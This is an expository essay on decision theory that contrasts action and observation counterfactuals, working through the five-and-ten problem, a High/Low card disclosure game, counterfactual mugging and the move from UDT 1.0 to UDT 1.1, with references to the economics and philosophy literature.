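# Observation counterfactuals, action counterfactuals and the case for updateless decision theory

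## What is the difference between imagining another action and imagining another observation?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, where an agent is anything that observes part of the world and acts on it, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Before making an observation, the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be. These probabilities are its *prior*. After the observation, it *updates* by replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what it saw. It then compares its available actions and takes the one with the best expected result.

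An agent comparing actions will take only one of them, so the comparison rests partly on claims about things that never happen. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals. An *action counterfactual* concerns what would happen if the agent took a different action. An *observation counterfactual* concerns what the world would be like, including the agent's own response, if the agent had observed something different. A doctor looking at a clean X-ray can ask what would happen if she put the arm in plaster anyway, or what she would have done if the X-ray had shown a break. The first question is plainly part of deciding what to do, but the second seems pointless because there is no break.

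Imagining another observation is not always pointless, according to *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Embedded Agency* calls an agent "embedded" if it is part of the environment it acts on, smaller than that environment and made of the same sort of stuff. Someone playing a video game, by contrast, is outside the game and interacts with it only through a screen and a controller. An embedded agent can study itself as it would study anything else in its surroundings, and others can study it too.

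### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge already makes trouble for action counterfactuals. In the five-and-ten problem an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10. But suppose the agent can work out its own behaviour, as a program with access to its own source code might, and has become certain that it will take the $5. To evaluate the alternative it asks for the probability of some outcome B given A, the event that it takes the $10. It has already given A a probability of zero, so A and B together also have probability zero, and the usual formula yields

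P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0.

That is undefined, so the agent has nothing to compare with the $5.

Reasoning by logical proof has a worse result, because it can lead a program to choose $5 over $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what each bill would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If the program found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5 and get $5, and the part about the $10 would be true because the program didn't take the $10. The program can prove that finding such a proof would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a system that can prove "a proof of this sentence would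 make it true" can prove the sentence itself. So the program, given enough time to search, finds what Demski and Garrabrant call a spurious proof and takes the $5.

People do not seem to get stuck like this. Demski gave an everyday example in the discussion under *Decision Theory* (2018), the blog post by abramdemski and Garrabrant that this part of the survey builds on. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what taking the $5 would involve. Perhaps she can only picture it by supposing that she has gone blind. This does no harm, because she takes the $10. A formal reasoner can instead know that it will take the $5 and have absurd ideas about taking the $10. Because it never takes the $10, nothing in its experience corrects those ideas.

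The obvious fix is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. This removes the zero probability but does not guarantee a sensible answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines doing so with damaged circuits, so it goes left. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally has a related flaw, because a forced action may have different consequences from a deliberate one. Garrabrant also mentions the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will do something does something else. Such an agent can eventually prove the right facts about both bills, but Garrabrant adds that the rule may fail if the agent's proof search can prove a combined statement without proving one of its parts.

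### From predictors to observation counterfactuals

A reader had proposed an agent that always assigns a tiny chance to taking the other action. In the same reply that brings up the chicken rule, Garrabrant gave this agent a twin with the same source code, facing the same two bills, and added a checker that pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the two will act alike, which favours the $10. By the argument from Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes the $10 look worthless. If it falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5, and the conclusion of the spurious proof is again true. The agent's uncertainty about its own action doesn't help, because it can still prove what its twin does.

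That can happen with twins or with predictors. A *predictor* is someone or something that can work out how the agent would respond to an observation, even one the agent never makes. Demski and Garrabrant go from the five-and-ten problem to predictors, and then to the idea that an agent should control its whole pattern of responses.

Suppose a predictor that is never wrong announces which of the two bills the agent is about to take. If the agent would go along with either announcement, both would be true, so the agent may hear "five" and end up with $5. If the agent would take the $10 whatever it heard, "five" would be a false prediction, so the predictor never makes it. The agent avoids hearing "five" because of how it *would* respond. It is therefore useful for the agent to choose a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. To do so, it has to think about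 observations it has not made and may never make.

Demski and Garrabrant define observation counterfactuals as imagining what the world would be like if one had observed different facts. Most of what the agent imagines in such a case is beyond its influence. A different card or coin flip, for example, would have been a matter of luck. The agent's own response is the only part of the imagined world that its way of choosing determines, and a predictor may already have acted on that response.

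Without a predictor, the agent's response to an observation it didn't make still exists, but it has no bearing on what to do now. A *branch* is one way things could go, identified by what the agent observes. If nobody reacts to the agent's responses in other branches, the expected value of a policy is a sum with one term per branch, where each term is the probability of the observation times the value of the action taken there. Each term can be maximized separately. A predictor links the terms, so changing the action in one branch changes the payoff in another.

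According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, Demski and Garrabrant first released the text in 2018, followed with the version cited here in early 2019, and substantially updated all versions in August 2020. They did not distinguish observation counterfactuals from action counterfactuals by name until that last revision. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the update and listed Newcomblike problems, in which an agent deals with copies or predictions of itself, among the new discussions.

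### The High/Low card game

Their example uses a second player who thinks clearly instead of an all-knowing predictor. Alice receives a random card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1−p)² dollars if it is high.

Bob does best by reporting his true belief. If he believes the card is high with probability q and reports p, his expected loss is (1−q)p² + q(1−p)², which is smallest when p = q. Alice therefore wants him to believe the card is low. They play only once, so neither can build a reputation. Bob is in another room and cannot see her face, but he is good at reasoning about her.

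Alice looks at her card and it is low. Should she show it?

Using an action counterfactual, she can quickly conclude that she should show the card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result the game allows. If she keeps it hidden, she loses something unless Bob is sure that it is low. Because she has updated on seeing a low card, she assigns probability zero to the branch with the high card, so that branch doesn't affect her expected loss.

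The observation counterfactual is what would have happened if the card had been high. Had Alice been someone who shows low cards, Bob would have known what to make of a card she kept hidden. He would have said 1 and she would have lost a dollar. Alice has four policies that involve no randomising, and against a Bob who knows which one she follows they come out like this:

| Alice's policy | Bob's p, low card | Bob's p, high card | Loss, low card | Loss, high card | Average loss |
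|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

The last three rows are identical because under each of those policies Bob always learns the card, either by seeing it or by inferring it when Alice doesn't show it. Compared with never showing, a policy of showing low cards saves Alice 25 cents when the card is low and costs her an extra 75 cents when it is high. Before the deal, the two cases are equally likely, so she would want to commit visibly to keeping the card hidden.

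There is a general reason behind the table. Alice's expected loss is the average of p², and for any varying quantity the average of the square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average of p is not up to her. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economics paper on how one party can shape what another believes, note that Bayes's law restricts the expectation of a listener's later beliefs and nothing else about them. Here that expectation has to equal the prior, one half. So

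expected loss = (1/2)² + variance of p = 1/4 + variance of p.

If Bob reads Alice's policy correctly, her average loss is 25 cents plus the variance, in dollars, of p, the probability he gives to her card being high. When Bob always learns the card, p is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its variance is 1/4 and she loses 50 cents on average. If she randomises, showing a low card half the time and never showing a high one, Bob takes a hidden card to be high with probability 2/3, and her average loss is about 33 cents. Variance cannot be negative, so no policy can bring her average loss below 25 cents. Governments that "neither confirm nor deny" rely on the same reasoning, since that reply protects a secret only if officials also give it when there is nothing to hide.

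Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, Vladimir Nesov's problem in which an agent is rewarded after one coin result only if it would have paid after the other. They use it to introduce updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what its earlier self would have committed to do.

### What if Bob's expectations are fixed?

The table assumes that Bob's estimate for a hidden card changes when Alice's policy does. Suppose instead that he expects her never to show her card, and will answer a hidden card with 1/2 whatever her policy is. Then Alice does better to show a low card. She loses nothing when the card is low and still loses only 25 cents when it is high, so her average loss falls to 12.5 cents. Showing a low card is also better for any other fixed, positive probability that Bob assigns to a hidden card being high.

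Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s as voluntary disclosure, and their classic result counts against keeping the card hidden. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, and identify two assumptions behind it. The sender has hard evidence, so she can withhold part of the truth but cannot lie, and she cannot commit in advance to what she will disclose. The receiver draws conclusions from what she leaves out. In the classical models this leads to full disclosure, a result known as "unravelling". Among any group of silent senders, the one with the best news gains by disclosing it. The receiver then thinks less well of those who are still silent, so the sender with the next-best news discloses too, and so on. With two cards this takes one step, because a sender with the low card shows it and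 the receiver can infer that a hidden card is high.

"Never show" is therefore not an equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Titova and Zhang (2025) show in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that in any equilibrium of their model, the sender does at least as well in each state of the world as she would by revealing that state, because she can always reveal it. Alice with a low card loses 25 cents under "never show" and would lose nothing by showing it. The theorem covers receivers with a finite list of actions, whereas Bob can name any probability, but the same reasoning applies to Alice.

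Bob's freedom to name any number also matters. Titova and Zhang point out that unravelling can fail when the receiver has only a few options. If a customer can only buy or not buy, the seller of an excellent product may not mind being grouped with sellers of decent ones, as long as the customer buys. Alice's position is different because Bob can adjust his number to reflect any doubt, which leaves her worse off.

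Some senders don't need the ability to commit. Ali and colleagues study senders who never strictly gain by revealing everything, such as a buyer facing a monopolist who would charge her exactly what she admits the product is worth to her. They prove that such a sender can get arbitrarily close in equilibrium to whatever she could have achieved by committing in advance. Alice, by contrast, gains 25 cents by revealing a low card. Because of this temptation, the ability to commit is worth 25 cents to her on average, which is the gap between the first row of the table and the rest.

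*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two known limits on unravelling: disclosure may cost something, and the receiver may be unsure whether the sender has any information to disclose. Both apply to Alice and affect how far the card game generalises. If showing the card cost her 30 cents and Bob expected her never to show, she would have no reason to show a low card, so "never show" would be stable without any commitment. Showing low cards would also be stable if Bob took every hidden card to be high. If there were an even chance that Alice could not show her card, a hidden card would be high with probability 2/3, and her average loss would drop from 50 cents to about 33. Being unable to show helps her for the same reason that a binding promise would.

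*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, much as theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If Bob is like those receivers, the policy of showing low cards and hiding high ones is better than the table suggests.

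Economists agree with Demski and Garrabrant on the arithmetic but differ over what Alice should hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise. In an equilibrium analysis, she holds Bob's expectations fixed, because he formed them before she moved and her choice can't change them. Demski and Garrabrant let his expectations vary with her choice, because he formed them by working out how someone like her would choose. For a person with an ordinary, opaque mind, the economists' assumption is often better, and "never show" then needs a promise that Bob can see, a penalty for breaking it, or a way to make the card impossible to show. For an agent whose reasoning Bob can follow accurately, choosing as it would have committed to choose has the same effect as a promise.

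Bob does not have to predict perfectly for this to matter. Suppose that he correctly foresees Alice's policy with probability a, and otherwise expects her never to show. Switching to a policy of showing low cards still saves her 25 cents when the card is low. When the card is high, the switch costs her 75 cents if Bob has foreseen it and nothing if he has not. Never showing is therefore the better policy when 75a exceeds 25, which means when a is greater than one third.

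## Should an agent pay a cost for the sake of what it might have observed instead?

When Alice hides a low card, she loses 25 cents that she could have kept. She benefits from hiding it only in the branch where her card is high. Vladimir Nesov posed a starker choice of the same kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Omega is an imaginary predictor that is completely honest and never wrong. It tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Nothing else depends on what the agent does now.

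Before the toss the two results are equally likely, so a policy of paying has an average value of

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = +$4,950.

An agent whose policy is to refuse gains and loses nothing in either branch. But after seeing tails, an agent that updates assigns heads a probability of zero, so it compares a certain loss of $100 with no loss and refuses to pay.

Paying can be the better policy on average even if the coin is biased against heads or Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. The prize is a hundred times the payment, so if Omega predicts perfectly, paying is better whenever the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101. If the coin is fair and Omega is equally good at recognising payers and refusers, paying is better whenever Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

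Nesov added conditions that remove the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing from a reputation. It first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 for refusing. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world, so someone who believed this might pay for the sake of real copies of themselves who saw heads. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically all of those worlds.

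A reader of the post offered a more familiar comparison. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks you for the $100. Repaying him seems fair, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another reader pointed out that you have to go on living next to him. It is also unclear whether he would have withheld a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one.

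### How the mugging matches the card game

The equivalence that Demski and Garrabrant see between this problem and the card game lies in their structure, since the sums are different:

| | Counterfactual mugging | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Tails | A low card |
| The costly response | Pay Omega | Keep the card hidden |
| Cost in this branch | $100 | 25¢ |
| Benefit in the other branch | $10,000 | 75¢ |
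| Average gain from the policy | $4,950 | 25¢ |

In each case the agent can do better in the branch it is in, but an agent that does so loses more in the other branch than it gains in this one, because someone there correctly predicts how it would respond here and acts on that prediction.

The match is not perfect, because after heads the agent has nothing to decide, whereas Alice has a choice with either card. The odds also matter less to Alice. If the card is high with probability h, she loses h² on average if she never shows it and h if Bob always learns what it is. Since h² is smaller than h for every h between 0 and 1, she would want to commit to hiding the card whatever the odds, but Omega's offer is a bad one if heads was unlikely enough.

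Garrabrant prefers the card version because nobody in it offers a strange deal. A person who meets Omega may suspect a trick and refuse to take the problem seriously. Bob only wants to estimate a probability correctly, and Alice creates the problem herself by trying to keep a secret.

### Acting on a commitment that nobody made

The most common argument for paying is that the agent would have committed to it before the toss. One of Nesov's readers imagined the coin landing heads and Omega saying that it would have handed over $10,000, but had predicted a refusal. The reader argued that anyone would then wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person requires paying when the coin lands tails. A second reader answered that by the time Omega asks, the two results are no longer equally likely, and paying does not make the agent any more likely to get the $10,000.

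An agent that can rewrite itself has a stronger reason to become one that pays. If somebody offers it the chance today to become an agent that will pay Omega tomorrow, ordinary expected-value reasoning favours accepting, because tomorrow's coin could still land either way. A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski's later post on the problem, concluded that studying theories that refuse to pay is a waste of time, since an intelligent machine would not keep them for long. This is a good argument about future coins, but it doesn't apply to the agent in Nesov's story, which has already seen tails and has no such reason to change itself. That agent pays only if it has already adopted a general rule of doing what it would have committed to do, or if the rule is right even for an agent that never adopted it.

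Philosophers have argued for decades over similar cases, in which it is useful to commit to an act but not to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. Because you can foresee this tonight, it is hard to form the intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that you should drink. On their view, a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating serves them best overall, which sometimes means being resolute, or sticking to a plan they did well to adopt. Many other philosophers find it absurd to drink the toxin after the money has arrived.

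Counterfactual mugging is harder to defend on these grounds. The toxin drinker has a plan to stick to and has the million dollars, while Nesov's agent has neither a plan nor a prize. Defending its decision to pay therefore requires a theory in which an agent should honor a commitment it never made.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, constructs such a theory while arguing against a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. She will lose her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking the next one leaves her slightly better off, so she takes them all and loses Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve loses Eden because she cannot bind herself to stop, not because her reasoning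 is faulty. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Her success in that problem does not defend a theory that leads her to lose Eden when she cannot bind herself.

Meacham's alternative, "cohesive" decision theory, has the agent do whatever it would have bound itself to do. A strategy here assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and its value is

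value of a strategy = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w).

The sum runs over every possible world w. The term ic(w : strategy) is the initial probability of w, supposing the agent follows the strategy, and iu(w) is how much the agent initially values w. An agent whose initial probabilities for heads and tails are equal will pay Omega. It doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier promise, and on this point Meacham differs from Gauthier and McClennen. It is hard to say which probabilities count as initial. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first ones the agent ever had, and prefers the ones it ought to have with no evidence.

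### Does a branch matter if it isn't real?

People who would refuse to pay Omega can accept the arithmetic. They agree that an agent that refuses would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had come up heads, but they think this is irrelevant because the agent knows it didn't. Repeating that payers do better on average doesn't help, because the average includes the heads branch, and the two sides disagree about whether to count that branch.

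Demski replies that the objection is circular too. An agent that sets the heads branch aside because it knows the branch isn't real is judging *updatefully*, by probabilities updated on everything it has observed. The alternative is to judge *updatelessly*, by the prior, even after observing. Nobody can settle which is right by assuming one of them. Meacham responds in the same way to people who ask why an agent should do what was reasonable by its initial probabilities when it has better ones now. If "reasonable" just means having the highest expected value by current probabilities, the question presupposes the standard theory.

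So far neither side has the better argument. Demski tries to settle the matter by asking what decision theory is for. People work on it ahead of time so that they will choose better later, and someone who thinks about Omega ahead of time has to allow for both results. From that position, paying is the better policy. Demski adds that learning something doesn't normally overturn a plan that already allowed for it. You might set out for a shop and turn back on hearing that it is closed, but you wouldn't plan to go even if it was closed and then abandon that plan on learning that it was. An updateful agent does something like this when it wants its future self to pay Omega after tails, then refuses once tails comes up.

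This seems right about agents that have thought about such cases in advance, but it is less persuasive for agents that haven't. It also depends on what the agent wants. An agent could care only about what happens in the branch it finds itself in, so that once it has seen tails, money after heads is worth nothing to it. Its preferences before and after the toss will conflict, and it would pay for a way to bind its later choice. That is a real disadvantage, but such preferences are not contradictory, and calculating average payoffs won't change them.

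Some people try to avoid the disagreement by supposing that Omega predicts by simulating the agent whenever the coin comes up heads. An agent that hears "tails" may then be the simulation, in which case its payment wins $10,000 for the agent outside. If the two possibilities are equally likely, paying is again worth $4,950 on average, this time by updateful reasoning. But the argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the outside one and Omega does predict by simulation. It also requires Omega to tell the simulation something false, and Nesov's Omega is always honest.

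### When payers do better whichever way the coin lands

A symmetric version of the problem, called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, removes the sacrifice. Omega tosses a coin, announces the result and asks for $100 either way. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the *other* result. There are four policies:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
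|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that treats its response to the other result as fixed will refuse to pay, because refusing saves it $100 either way. It reasons the same way after heads and after tails, so it always ends up with nothing, while an agent that always pays nets $9,900. Here the refuser can't say that its losses are only in an unreal branch, because it is $9,900 worse off in the actual one.

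Defenders of the updateless view take this to show that an agent should evaluate whole policies, not single actions. The obvious objection is that an agent can have a selfish reason to pay, even if it doesn't care about any other branch. If it knows that it makes both decisions by the same reasoning, then by paying after heads it can conclude that it would also have paid after tails, and that Omega will therefore give it $10,000 in its own branch. The usual answer is that the two responses need not be linked, because the agent sees how the coin landed and can pay in one case and refuse in the other. Omega could also make the two decisions less alike by asking for $200 after tails instead of $100. Agents that always pay would still get $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails.

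The symmetric version does refute the principle that an agent can ignore how it would have responded to anything it knows it didn't observe, because its response to the other coin result determines how much money it has now. But paying in Nesov's original mugging also means giving up money for the sake of the other branch, so an agent could consistently pay in the symmetric version and refuse in the original.

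Betting could make the gain certain in Nesov's version too if the agent knew about the game beforehand, but Nesov rules that out. Suppose the agent could bet at even odds before the toss, and put $5,050 on tails. If the coin came up tails, it would win the bet and pay Omega $100, leaving it $4,950 ahead. If the coin came up heads, it would receive $10,000 and lose the bet, again leaving it $4,950 ahead. A payer could add this bet to whatever bet a refuser makes, and so end up with $4,950 more than the refuser however the coin landed.

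### Who receives the gain?

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* divides these cases into "all-upside" and "mixed-upside". In all-upside cases, updateless reasoning leaves the agent better off in the situation where it chooses. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes are real when it chooses.

Some versions of Newcomb's problem are all-upside cases. A predictor has put $1 million in the first of two boxes if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. The second box always contains $1,000. Meacham discusses a version with transparent boxes, in which the agent sees the contents before choosing. An agent that would take both boxes whatever it saw will find the first one empty, while an agent that would take only the first will find $1 million in it. Demski's own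 example is Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the boxes are closed but the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. An agent that uses this knowledge takes both boxes, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves the first one empty.

A reader objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case, and argued that the cases differ in whether the agent can rule out its own situation by choosing differently. If the agent looking at a full box were going to take both boxes, the box would not have been full, but the agent that has seen tails is in that situation whether or not it pays. Demski agreed, and added that all-upside choices replace some possibilities with definitely better ones, while mixed-upside choices are a gamble.

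Whether that gamble is worth taking depends on the prior. Two agents can both know that the coin landed tails and still disagree about whether to pay, because one initially gave heads a probability of a half and the other gave it one in a thousand. They would not disagree in an all-upside case. This is why the symmetric version, where always paying beats never paying whichever way the coin lands, gives so little support to paying in the original. According to Demski, one can construct decision theories that get the all-upside cases right without accepting mixed-upside sacrifices, but a natural theory is unlikely to accept those sacrifices and get the all-upside cases wrong. Alice's low card is a mixed-upside case like the mugging, since she actually loses 25 cents.

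### A predictor that rewards refusal

Another of Nesov's readers invented a rival to Omega. No-mega is just as honest and just as good at predicting, but it gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. It asks for nothing. Now suppose that an agent has to open a box. No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its coin and plays the usual game. Before opening the box, the agent can commit itself to a policy:

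value of paying = (1 − p) × $4,950

value of refusing = p × $10,000

Paying is better when 4,950(1 − p) is greater than 10,000p, or when p is below 4,950/14,950 (about 0.33). A comment under the post gives the threshold as 9/29 (about 0.31) because its author used a prize only ten times the payment.

One response is that an agent talking to Omega knows that Omega exists and has no evidence of No-mega. A defender of updateless reasoning can't easily use this response, because it requires the agent to update on having met Omega. A better response is that the agent could just as well imagine a third being that secretly rewards people who *would* have paid. If the agent's prior gives No-mega and this third being equal probability, and they offer equal prizes, the prizes cancel out and the decision depends only on Omega's offer.

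The No-mega example shows that paying is not a good policy in general unless the agent has some reason to expect to gain more from predictors who reward payers than it loses to predictors who punish them. It doesn't show that paying is wrong in Nesov's problem, where Omega is the only predictor. It is hard to say what such a reason would be when the predictors are imaginary, but the card game provides one. Alice's incentive to hide a low card comes entirely from Bob's trying to guess well, not from any wish to reward her. A No-mega for the card game would have to deliberately reward people for being disposed to show low cards, and predictors like that are probably rarer than people who try to guess what someone is hiding.

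## How does updateless decision theory use the observations an agent did not make?

A year before Meacham published cohesive decision theory, Wei Dai proposed a similar rule on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai combined several ideas from the forum's discussions, most importantly Nesov's. Nesov had spent months arguing that an agent should choose its whole strategy at once and not update, and had devised counterfactual mugging to show where this makes a difference. Dai credited Nesov with that solution and claimed only to have restated it to make it easier to understand. The theory became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT.

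Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision-making program of an AI. The program, S, receives an input X containing everything the AI remembers and perceives, and must return an output. To decide, S works out what would follow if it returned Y on input X. Most directly, anything in the world that runs S on X will get Y. If a predictor instead runs a different program that always gives the same answers as S, its prediction also depends on Y.

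The agent uses the input it received to identify which response it is now choosing, but not to rule out worlds where the input would have been different. If its response doesn't affect such a world, the agent can ignore that world, because it adds the same amount to every option. If the response does affect it, the world counts with its full prior probability. Diffractor, the pseudonym of a researcher who later worked on the theory, explains in *UDT1.01* (2024) that an observation tells you where you are among the possibilities and does not eliminate the others.

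Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program. The agent, S, starts with $100. If the coin lands on the losing side, the program runs S and takes the $100 if S pays. If the coin lands on the winning side, the program runs Omega's prediction of whether S would have paid on the losing side, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is yes. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays ends up with $4,950 more on average than one that refuses.

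### Choosing a response or choosing a policy

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, selects only the response to the current observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it as

π\*(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of E[u | π\*(o) = a].

Here o is the agent's observation, and A(o) is the set of actions it can then take. The agent's policy is π\*, so π\*(o) is its response to o. The utility u measures how much the agent values the outcome. E[u | …] is the expected utility, calculated from the prior, if the statement after the bar is true, and "argmax" picks the action that makes this expected utility largest.

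An updateful agent maximises E[u | o and π\*(o) = a]. As the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, UDT 1.0 does not condition on o, so it maximises E[u | π\*(o) = a]. After tails in Nesov's mugging, the updateful calculation gives −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, while UDT 1.0's gives $4,950 and $0.

In 2010 Dai replaced this with UDT 1.1, which selects the whole policy:

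π\* = argmax over π in Π of E[u | π\* = π].

Π is the set of all available policies, and π is any one of them. Once the agent has found the best policy, it takes the action which that policy assigns to its actual observation. In the mugging it has nothing to decide after heads, so it compares only two policies, paying after tails and refusing. If utility is just money, E[u | π\* = π] is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent adopts the policy of paying and pays when it sees tails.

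UDT 1.0 leads to the same action here because the agent has only one response to choose. Dai had assumed that an agent choosing each response well would always arrive at the best policy, but recalls in a comment under *UDT1.01* later finding an apparent counterexample.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a red button and a green one. The agent presses one of them. The experimenter then erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. It knows these rules throughout. Let q be the probability it gives to its other instance pressing green. Then

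expected value of green = 10q

expected value of red = 5(1 − q).

Red is better when q is less than one third. A UDT 1.0 agent whose estimate of q is that low on both turns presses red twice and gets $5. The low estimate turns out to be right, although both instances would have preferred the $10 from pressing green twice. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four combinations of buttons and presses green both times.

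The problem arises only because the agent can tell the turns apart. If they looked identical, it would choose one response for both, so choosing green would mean pressing green twice. The problem can also arise without memory loss. In the wiki's example, an agent sees how a coin landed and picks either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other result would have picked differently. UDT 1.0 can lead it to take the $10 if, as before, it gives its counterpart less than a one-third chance of choosing the $20. Diffractor compares the versions of the agent to players in a game who all want the same thing but can still end up in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached together.

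Choosing whole policies can take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions at each of ten steps and makes one of two possible observations between each step and the next. It could have to choose after any of 1,023 different observation histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. Diffractor argues that no shortcut works in general, because for any policy there could be an environment that rewards that policy and punishes all the others.

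### When updating does no harm

Most of the time an agent loses nothing by updating. Let φ be the statement "I respond to observation o₁ with action a". Demski and colleagues divide the expected utility of doing so into branches:

E[u | φ] = Σ P(o | φ) × E[u | φ, o].

The sum runs over every observation o the agent might make, and P(o | φ) is the prior probability of making it if φ is true. Suppose the choice of a affects neither these probabilities nor the expected utility in any branch except o₁. Then the other terms are the same whatever a is, and the agent need only maximise E[u | φ, o₁], as an updateful agent does. If this is true of every observation, choosing after observing gives the best policy.

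In the mugging, by contrast, deciding to pay after tails raises the payoff after heads from nothing to $5,000. An updateful agent that sees tails ignores that payoff and refuses to pay, which is the better policy only if the prior probability of heads was low enough.

Dai gives an example in which an updateless agent reproduces the effect of updating. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. It scores more for accurate probabilities. The agent chooses the set of answers with the best average score across every possible order of the balls. Its answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. In four ninths of those, the second ball is also red, so its best answer is 4/9. An agent that updates also answers 4/9, because four of the nine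 remaining balls are red.

This agreement is close to the usual reason for updating. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the primary justification for it. An agent is dynamically consistent if its updated preferences respect the choices it planned to make before it knew what it would observe. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) proves how this requirement relates to expected utility and updating. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* offers a biological counterpart, in which the policy that maximises an organism's expected reproductive output is the one that maximises expected output given each signal. But if an agent's response to one signal also changes what happens after another, updating can make it abandon the plan it would have made beforehand, and dynamic consistency is then a reason not to update.

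### What an agent can safely take as given

Garrabrant had already used almost the same conditions to define what it is to observe something. According to Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, an agent observes an event if two things are true:

1. The agent's choice cannot affect whether the event happens.
2. If the event does not happen, the agent's choice cannot affect anything it cares about.

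An agent that meets both conditions can safely choose as if the event had happened. It doesn't matter whether the event really has.

The mathematics behind "cannot affect" starts with a finite set of possible worlds and some basic questions about them, called factors. Every combination of answers to the factors picks out exactly one world. Any other question has a *history*, which is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors, and Garrabrant uses orthogonality to express that one thing has no effect on another.

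Counterfactual mugging needs two factors: how the coin lands, and whether the agent pays if it lands tails. They give four worlds.

| | Agent would pay after tails | Agent would refuse after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Coin lands heads | $10,000 | $0 |

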